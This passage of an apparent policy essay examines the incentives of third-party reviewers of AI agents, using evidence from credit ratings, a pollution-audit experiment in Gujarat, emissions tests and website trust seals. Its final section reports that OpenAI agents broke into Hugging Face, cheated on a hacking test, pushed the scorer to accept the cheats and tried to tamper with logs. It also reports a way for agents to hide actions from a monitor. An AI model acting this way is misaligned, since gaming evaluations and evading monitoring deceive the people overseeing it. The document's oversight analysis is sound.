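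The result on competition depends heavily on the trusting investors. The model assumes there are enough of them for some shopping always to occur, and if every investor were sophisticated, no shopping would occur. That assumption looks reasonable for tool servers, where the volunteers in Song and colleagues' experiment chose malicious servers about as often as chance would predict. It is less obviously reasonable for a bank that has its own security staff and can demand every report the developer commissioned. The main model also takes each agency's accuracy as given, so it leaves out a usual argument for competition, that rivals might develop better tests.

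Bolton and colleagues consider an agency that can choose its accuracy after receiving its fee. Paying the agency upfront, whatever its rating, removes its reason to lie. But if nobody can hold it to a standard of accuracy, it does as little work as possible, and sellers who foresee this don't hire it. A single agency whose fee depends on the rating invests in accuracy, provided others can observe how accurate it is. A fee that depends on the rating can therefore encourage an agency both to work carefully and to lie about the result.

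A seller may not need a second agency to get a good rating. In an extension of the model, a seller with a bad rating restructures the investment until the part it sells just meets the standard for a good rating. The procurement agent's developer could do something similar by changing the agent to catch the particular forged invoices that fooled it, then resubmitting it. The change might be a real improvement or a very narrow one, and the customer would see the same pass in both cases.

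### The reputation argument

Reviewers often answer such worries by pointing to their reputation. Developers pay for a reviewer's approval because customers believe it. Once customers know that a reviewer is lax, they learn nothing from its approval, and developers have no reason to pay for it. A reviewer that hides a fault therefore risks all its future business for the sake of one client.

The argument has some force. Suppose the testing firm has 20 clients, each worth $500,000, and would lose all of them if anyone discovered that it had hidden a fault. The penalty L is then $10 million. Even with a 5% chance of discovery, hiding the fault costs $500,000 on average, more than the $300,000 that reporting it costs, so the firm should report it.

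Both sides can cite the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing the company, and ignored signs of fraud. Bolton and colleagues cite the firm's downfall to show how severely a certifier can be punished. Losing its reputation did hurt the firm in the end, but the prospect of that loss had not kept its auditors honest.

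The argument holds only if failures come to light often enough. The chance of discovery is the product of several chances. Suppose a hidden fault has a 50% chance of causing a visible loss, investigators have a 40% chance of tracing the loss to that fault, and people then blame the reviewer 25% of the time. The chance of discovery is then 5%. If people always blamed the reviewer once investigators had traced the fault, it would be 20%, which was enough to reverse the result in the first example.

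Blame is especially hard to assign when an agent fails. The developer may have changed the instructions after the review, or the customer may have connected a tool server that the reviewer never saw. The reviewer can say that the fault was outside the scope of the review, and may be right. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is a somewhat extreme assumption. Without it, reviewers' reputations would suffer for honest mistakes as well as for lies.

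A dominant client also weakens the argument. If the firm's total business is still $10 million but one client provides $8 million of it, reporting a fault in that client's agent costs an average of 60% of $8 million, or $4.8 million. Hiding the fault costs an average of $2 million at most, even if there is a 20% chance of discovery and discovery would lose the firm every client. Bolton and colleagues also predict more inflation for sellers who bring an agency large or repeated business. They cite a finding by the American financial regulator, the SEC, that 12 firms arranged 80% of a sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages, so an agency that offended one of those firms risked losing a lot of business.

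Some buyers want only the certificate. A purchasing manager may need one to satisfy an insurer or a rule, and may gain nothing personally from a strict review. Bolton and colleagues give the similar example of pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how their investments perform. A lax reviewer is still worth paying to such buyers, and they may prefer it if it is also cheap and quick. That reviewer may then attract the makers who most need leniency. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence of this among websites, where those with one company's privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

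Reputation also matters less to a reviewer that will not be in business for long. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency can go through cycles of building a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploiting it by selling inflated ones. A reviewer's good record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if its owners are about to sell the business or leave the field.

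### Incentives other than fees

A reviewer that takes no money from developers can still have something to lose. In the first model, V can stand for anything of value that the developer can withdraw.

Many reviewers of AI systems depend on developers for access. A non-profit that tests a model before release needs the developer to invite it back to test the next one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to argue that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access. An evaluator may also soften a finding in good faith, because it believes it will do more good by testing the next five models than by publishing one harsh paragraph.

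Adan and colleagues extend the point to computing power, funding and other resources. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources had at most partial independence. This is partly because they define an evaluator as independent only if it can keep working without anyone else's approval. Still, a reviewer with a contractual right to publish may be unable to run the next test if a company withdraws its free computing credits.

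The prospect of future employment affects individual reviewers more than reviewing firms. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have reviewed. A tester who hopes to join the procurement agent's developer may hesitate to embarrass it. But that hope can also encourage thorough testing, because finding a subtle fault is a good way to impress an employer who wants skilled testers. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger. The answer probably depends on whether the person hiring is the one whose release the finding delayed.

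Reviewers who own shares in a developer raise a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie note that some assessors will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their equity in those companies for some time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise expects private oversight bodies to recruit from the industry, and some of those recruits to have a direct or indirect financial interest in it. If a tester holds $1 million in a developer's shares and a critical report would lower their price by 2%, publishing it costs the tester $20,000. The person who writes the report may therefore have a financial reason to be lenient even when the testing firm has good reason to be strict.

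Donors have interests too. A foundation whose wealth is in technology shares would lose money if a report frightened investors. A foundation set up to reduce the dangers of AI might see the same report as proof that its grants are well spent.

### The pull towards alarming findings

A reviewer who finds no faults may be tempted to exaggerate. An alarming result can bring press coverage, grants, influence over policy and, for a security vendor, new customers, while a report that the agent paid every invoice correctly brings very little. In the first model's terms, exaggeration is worthwhile if the expected gain in attention and funding exceeds the expected harm to the reviewer from being found out.

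Exaggeration doesn't require dishonesty either. If a research group tries 20 scenarios on a sound agent, and each has a 5% chance of producing a disturbing result by accident, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. A group that writes up only that scenario is doing much the same thing as a developer that shows customers only the reviewer who passed its agent.

Customers rarely have the means to show that a reviewer wrongly passed an agent, whereas a developer has both the motive and the records to refute a false claim about its product. The risk of being refuted should make reviewers careful about specific accusations, but it does little to restrain claims that nobody can check yet, such as predictions about the next generation of agents.

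These arguments are about reviewers' motives, and having a motive to reach a finding doesn't make the finding wrong. Reviewers with inside access have more reason to be lenient, while outsiders who depend on donations or publicity have more reason to be alarmed, so a reader can't assume that the two biases cancel out in any particular report.

### Models of AI auditors

If reviewers have too little reason to find faults, one answer is to pay them for each fault they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) analyses this idea for a market in which AI companies must submit to private regulators licensed by the government. A regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Only a regulator that has invested can catch an unsafe company, and it does so with some probability.

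The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every regulator a fixed amount and take it back if an unsafe company gets past them. The table shows the regulator's payoff, calculated from Bova and colleagues' formulas with values from their simulations: diligence costs 1, the payment is 1.2, and a diligent regulator's detection rate is 60%.

| Behaviour of the companies | Bounty: diligent | Bounty: idle | Refundable payment: diligent | Refundable payment: idle |
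|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

With these values, a regulator on bounties always does better if it is idle. The main problem is in the middle row, where a diligent regulator makes the companies behave, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Under the refundable payment, a diligent regulator does better in that row because an idle one loses the payment. Diligence isn't worthwhile if the companies are always safe, since there is nothing to miss, and some regulators in the simulations became complacent.

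Bova and colleagues assume that the government learns of every miss. If it learned of only one in five, an idle regulator would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make diligence worthwhile. The case for refundable payments therefore depends on someone else checking the reviewers. The model covers only regulators' effort, because it assumes that regulators never lie or invent faults and that companies are matched with a regulator instead of shopping for one.

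Bounties look somewhat better if developers can't see how hard the reviewer is working. Economists model this with inspection games. In an invented example, a developer saves $100,000 by skipping safety work but pays a $500,000 fine if an auditor checks. An audit costs the auditor $10,000 and earns it $50,000 if the developer has skipped the work. If the auditor always checked, the developer would always comply and the auditor would lose money on every audit, but if it never checked, the developer would always skip. In the stable outcome, the auditor checks 20% of the time and the developer skips 20% of the time.

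If the fine doubles to $1 million, the auditor needs to check only 10% of the time to keep the developer indifferent about skipping, and the developer still skips 20% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require doubling the auditor's reward or halving the cost of an audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model of two AI systems trained together, one that solves tasks and one that audits it. That setting is very different from a testing firm and its client, but the same logic implies that penalties for developers don't replace incentives for reviewers.

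*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes exposing bad reviews by having reviewers check each other. Auditors of agent add-ons deposit a stake and vote on whether each add-on is malicious. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the rest lose part of their stake. In a simulation with 15 honest and five malicious auditors, the honest ones' balances grew from 100 to about 189 over 600 rounds. Auditors who were right 80% of the time still reached about 148.

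The scheme assumes that a bribe is smaller than the honest reward, which may not hold for an add-on that can empty bank accounts. It also assumes an honest majority. Each simulated round used only five of the 20 auditors, and if they are picked at random, malicious auditors will be in the majority about 7% of the time. The scheme gives less weight to auditors with a poor reputation, which should help once the malicious auditors have acquired one.

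Honest auditors are a harder problem when they share blind spots, as Kohli's AI judges did. If most auditors in this scheme missed the same hidden instruction, an auditor who reported it would lose part of their stake.

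## Experiments and field studies of auditors in other industries

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes who chooses and pays the reviewers of AI agents, then measures how their reports change. Researchers have run such an experiment on pollution auditors and collected related evidence on accountants, rating agencies, garages and factory inspectors. Most of these reviewers check things that are easier to measure than an agent's safety, which limits how far the results apply to AI agents.

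### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

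*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

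Hardly anyone trusted the audits. A group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports. A board official recalled suspecting some auditors but said "we had no proof", according to a Harvard teaching case (HKS Case Program, 2016).

Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the required samples. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

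### How the experiment worked

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
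3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These visits, called backchecks, were unannounced, and the staff measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

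Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of the two groups of reports. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found that only 41% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

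Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. Under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points, or 81% smaller.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. Honest firms volunteering for the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. These firms already knew how to take a correct reading, and did so more often when the terms rewarded it. The gap between their reported pollution levels and the backchecks also shrank, but by an amount that could be due to chance.

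The plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations of the backcheck readings, or by between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%, but the journal article does not give that figure.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It used its harshest measures, closure warnings and utility cutoffs, in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of those where it was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where plants expected serious consequences. Likewise, a truthful report that the procurement agent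 pays forged invoices may achieve little if the developer can release the agent anyway.

### Which part of the package did the work

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the board assigned auditors but paid them too little, the auditors couldn't afford to take the samples. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

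The accuracy payments began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, despite the flat fee and the backchecks. But the researchers did not randomise when the payments began, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

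The evidence on backchecks alone is more tentative. When the colleges started backchecking plants under the old system, firms that had recently been backchecked began reporting more accurately at those plants. Their clients still chose and paid them, so the risk of a second measurement seems to have had some effect by itself.

A modest rate of backchecks can create a large risk for an auditor who lies habitually. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. Backchecks could therefore raise the chance of discovery enough to make honest reporting the better choice for the auditor, as long as the second measurement reliably exposed a false one.

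The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat adopted parts of the design. 3ie, which supported the evaluation, reports that the board's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the study's findings. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment part of its national audit rules, but left fees to later guidelines. The rules also include audits that a project's owner assigns among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear how much say owners will keep in choosing auditors. The experiment does not show how well either scheme works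 without the rest of the package.

### What a second reviewer can recheck

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because the amount of dust in a chimney has a true value. Two teams with the same equipment can measure it a few days apart and expect similar results. Some questions about the procurement agent can be checked this way, but many of the important ones can't.

| Question about the agent | Can a second reviewer check the answer? |
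|---|---|
| Does the payment function have an upper limit? | Yes, by inspecting the settings |
| How many of these 1,000 test invoices does it pay wrongly? | Yes, apart from random variation, if the version is the same |
| Could any forged invoice fool it? | A successful forgery proves that one could, but failed attempts don't prove that none could |
| Does it behave differently when it recognises a test? | Only partly, since it may recognise the second test too |
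| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No, because honest reviewers can disagree about how much risk is acceptable |

Even a question with a measurable answer can be hard to backcheck. Suppose the testing firm reports two wrong payments in 100 runs, and a second reviewer finds six in another 100. If both were honest and the agent's true failure rate was 4%, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five, so it would be unfair to cut the firm's pay on that evidence. Chance would be a very poor explanation for a gap of 20 against 60 in 1,000 runs each, but that requires ten times as many runs. The second reviewer also needs the exact version that the firm tested, which the developer may have replaced by then.

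Planted faults are a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Someone could do this to the testing firm by secretly removing the payment limit from its copy of the agent. The firm's report could then be checked against a known fault, even though nobody knows everything else that is wrong with the agent. This method measures only whether reviewers find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so it can't show how well they would find unfamiliar ones.

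Paying a firm for accuracy could also distort its review. If the fee depends on the first two rows of the table, the firm has a reason to focus on those and neglect the search for new kinds of forgery. This was less of a danger in Gujarat, because the measurements were the main purpose of the audit.

### Bias that reviewers do not notice

Besides knowingly inventing readings, reviewers can favour a client without fully realising it, especially when the right answer is a matter of judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the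 others.

These auditors had no money at stake and good reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Still, the evidence is fairly weak. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the client had no effect, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the values they assigned to the disputed items.

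Half of the auditors had to work out the right accounting themselves before they saw the company's version, but this made no significant difference. Forming an opinion of an agent before reading the developer's test results may therefore not make a reviewer less biased, although it is still a sensible precaution.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each side. The advisers first gave their clients a report on the company's value. They then gave the researchers a private estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million value chosen by a panel of experts. The private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

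The advisers knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These amounts add up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups' estimates.

The experiment also varied how advisers were paid. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future work from the client. The bias in private estimates did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, but with fewer than 20 advisers in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. However, a third experiment paid every adviser a flat $9 and again found a clear gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, so a flat fee does not make a reviewer neutral if the reviewer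 works for one side.

This seems to conflict with the Gujarat result, where new incentives removed most of the false reports, but the settings differed. The plants in Gujarat had not hired their assigned auditors, so the auditors had no need to please them. Those auditors also reported measurements that someone might repeat, while the advisers estimated a value that left a lot of room for argument. And the advisers had to take a client's side before giving their own opinion.

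A testing firm is in a similar position if it helps a developer improve an agent and then reviews it. Its staff may sincerely come to see the remaining faults as minor. Deciding whether a fault is minor is much more like the accounting cases than like measuring dust, so a backcheck would do little to correct the error. Having different people do the two jobs might help, though the experiments did not test this.

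### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, or with lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of one. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds as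 well.

Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. He argues that contracting with an issuer should make it easier for an agency to obtain private information. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been lower because it had less information.

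Jiang and colleagues and Bonsall both found that ratings rose, but they interpret the rise differently. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found fits a conflict of interest, but it could also arise if inside information matters most for risky issuers. Bonsall's study has the advantage of comparing ratings with whether bonds later defaulted.

The same dispute could arise over agents, since a firm hired by the developer may be able to see the design of the agent's loop and question its engineers, while a firm hired by customers may get only the finished product. If customers paid for reviews but developers did not have to give those reviewers the access they give their own, reviews could become more independent but less accurate.

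Reviewers whom customers pay can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, gains from a good rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A company that has already spent a year installing the procurement agent might be in a similar position to the bond's owner. Its own reviewer might find it awkward to recommend removing the agent.

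### What more competition does

Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating industry for decades, until Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less correlated with the yields that investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults. The decline in accuracy matters because higher ratings alone could have meant that bonds had become safer.

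Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed that result. They re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. If Fitch grew fastest in industries that had high ratings for other reasons, a comparison that ignored those differences would wrongly attribute the high ratings to competition. Fitch's history is therefore not firm evidence that adding reviewers lowers standards.

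Emissions tests for cars provide much more data. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors had considerably higher pass rates, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study was observational, so differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the higher pass rate. But the customers' behaviour gives facilities a reason to be lenient, since a driver whose car fails can easily go elsewhere next time.

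Price rules limited how much these garages could compete by charging less, which made leniency a more useful way to attract customers. The same could happen with agent reviews if a government or an industry body fixed the fee but let developers choose the reviewer, whereas the Gujarat experiment fixed the fee and also removed the choice of auditor.

Most drivers want a pass and care little about how the garage reached it. A developer also wants its procurement agent to pass, but a fault that the reviewer misses could later lose the developer customers. Developers should therefore be less eager than drivers to find a lax reviewer, at least for faults that would hurt the developer. This incentive does not help much with a tool server that secretly copies data, because its maker would welcome a lax review.

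### Trust seals on websites

A certificate can be misleading if untrustworthy businesses are the most eager to get one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites' certifications with independent data on their safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to certifiers issuing seals without seriously checking whether recipients deserved them.

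Sites with seals can be more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without them, even if no seal ever makes a site worse. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 websites, 500 are untrustworthy. These sites benefit more from a seal because they have more suspicion to overcome, so 5% of them apply for one, compared with 2% of the honest sites. The certifier approves everyone, giving seals to 25 untrustworthy sites and 190 honest ones. As a result, 11.6% of the sites with seals are untrustworthy, compared with 4.9% of the sites without seals.

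If the certifier instead rejects 80% of the untrustworthy applicants and none of the honest ones, only five of its 195 seals (2.6%) go to untrustworthy sites, and the seal becomes a sign of trustworthiness. The same businesses apply in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the checking.

This applies fairly directly to tool servers, where a badge may certify only that the publisher owns a web domain. The maker of a malicious payment server has a strong reason to get such a badge, while a careful maker with an established name may not bother. TrendAI found similar numbers of issues in verified and unverified servers, a less extreme result than Edelman's for websites. But TrendAI counted mostly technical flaws, and an operator may intend to misuse data even when the server's code is sound.

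Reviews of whole agents are different, because a developer that wants to sell to banks may need one whether or not its agent is sound. If nearly every developer has to get a review, the choice to apply reveals very little, and the review's value depends on how many faulty agents the reviewer rejects.

### Training, familiarity and rotation

Large retailers and brands often require audits of working conditions in their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Less trained and less experienced teams also reported fewer, as did auditors who had been to the factory before.

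The study had no backchecks, so the number of reported violations is only a rough guide to accuracy. A buyer might choose to pay for audits at the factories that worry it most, and a returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has corrected the earlier ones. Statistical adjustments can reduce these problems but can't replace the random assignment used in Gujarat. Still, the results for payment agree with the experiment's, and the results for training suggest that a neutral reviewer who lacks skill will miss violations.

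The findings on returning auditors are the usual argument for rotation, which requires a reviewer to hand a client over to someone else after a set period. Familiarity may make a reviewer sympathetic, and a reviewer who can't be rehired has less reason to please the client. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation when Congress was reforming company audits in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

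Gujarat's old system shows that rotating auditors may achieve little on its own. Auditors were already limited to three years with each plant when they were reporting 93% of plants as within the particulate standard. Plants still chose the next auditor, so a firm that had to give up one client could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

There is also a serious case for letting reviewers return. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments longer than one year may be preferable in complex settings, such as a financial audit where the auditor must learn the client's books. Reviewing an agent is probably more like a financial audit than like taking a water sample. In an invented example, a new reviewer with 20 working days spends eight learning how the procurement agent's loop, permissions and servers fit together, leaving 12 for testing. A reviewer who tested the previous version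 needs only two days to catch up, leaving 18.

Suppose the extra time lets a returning reviewer find 75% of serious faults, while a new reviewer finds 60% and reports them all. The returning reviewer then does better only if they report more than 80% of what they find, since 80% of 75% is 60%. If friendship with the developer's staff leads them to leave out a tenth of their findings, they still do better than the new reviewer, but if they leave out a third, they do worse. Nobody has measured these percentages for agents, and they probably vary a lot between simple tool servers and large agent systems.

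Random assignment could also lower quality. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could take the required samples, so it mattered little which one a plant got. Reviewers of agents differ much more in what they know. Assigning the procurement agent to a team that specialises in biological weapons would be impartial but not very useful, so any draw would have to be limited to reviewers with relevant skills. If only two firms qualify, the developer can guess which one it will get, and each firm will expect to be assigned to that developer again.

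Testing firms could rotate individual staff instead of being rotated themselves. The finding on familiarity in Short and colleagues' study was about individual auditors, so a testing firm could send different people each year and have them start from the previous team's notes and test tasks. The new team would save some of the eight days of learning and would not yet be friendly with the developer's engineers. But the firm would still want to keep the client.

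## How outside reviews of AI developers have been arranged

Reviewers of AI developers also need to keep their clients, or at least their access. Some take no money from a developer but still need its permission to do the work. How much this affects a review depends on terms such as who chose the reviewer, how long the reviewer had, and who could cut material from the report. Developers seldom publish these terms, but several became known in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the largest developers came under pressure to be more open.

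### What developers disclose about outside tests

There are few good counts of outside reviews. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 agents, so at most four had a disclosed outside review of that kind.

Outside tests of the underlying model are easier to find, at least for the largest developers. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had commissioned tests of its model o3 from the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs. They tested early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI describes the work as open-ended, and says that it coordinates tests in areas such as hacking and deception while the outside teams apply their own methods. It includes their findings in its own launch documents "where possible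 and relevant", so it decides which of them most readers see.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its past evaluations as either a partnership or done without company involvement. Seven of the nine evaluations listed from March 2023 to April 2025 were partnerships. The other two covered models by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Outsiders can test a closed model before release only if its developer invites them.

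Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to AI companies' bargaining power, saying they "can almost dictate terms". Readers struggle to check the results because launch documents often give few details of how testers reached them. Some evaluators publish their full reports, but Conrad Stosz of Transluce called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

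Government institutes face similar limits. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a general way past its safeguards in six hours. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to test the final version properly. AISI's result therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's statements about the new ones.

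### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. It brought in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three had two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

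About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board during the attack. If all three investigators worked eight hours a day for all six days, they had about seven minutes on site for each agent. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI programs, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote on X that the programs' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

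The reviewers still found a good deal, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI allowed nearly all of this to appear. METR stated at the start of the full report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. However, OpenAI had defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to it. That may have been a sensible use of six days, but a company that sets the dates influences which events an investigator sees.

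Other reviews may be less open than this report. A developer gains little by removing an account of an attack that the victim and the press already know about, but much more by removing an account of a fault that nobody outside has noticed.

### Private reports and public summaries

The same summer, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

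OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The summary reported serious flaws, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

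A reader of the summary can't tell what else is in the 61 pages. If the summary doesn't mention a problem, such as staff ignoring the monitor's warnings, the reviewers may have found no such problem, they may have left it out to be brief, or OpenAI may have removed it. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold instructions for evading its monitor, but much less reason to hide that something is missing, since knowing this would hardly help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

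For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could reveal in the public report, which METR published in May.

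METR designed this exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than before each release, which avoids the kind of deadline that left SecureBio four days to test Astra. But a company that dislikes the first report can decline to take part in the next round, so METR has some reason to keep participants satisfied.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

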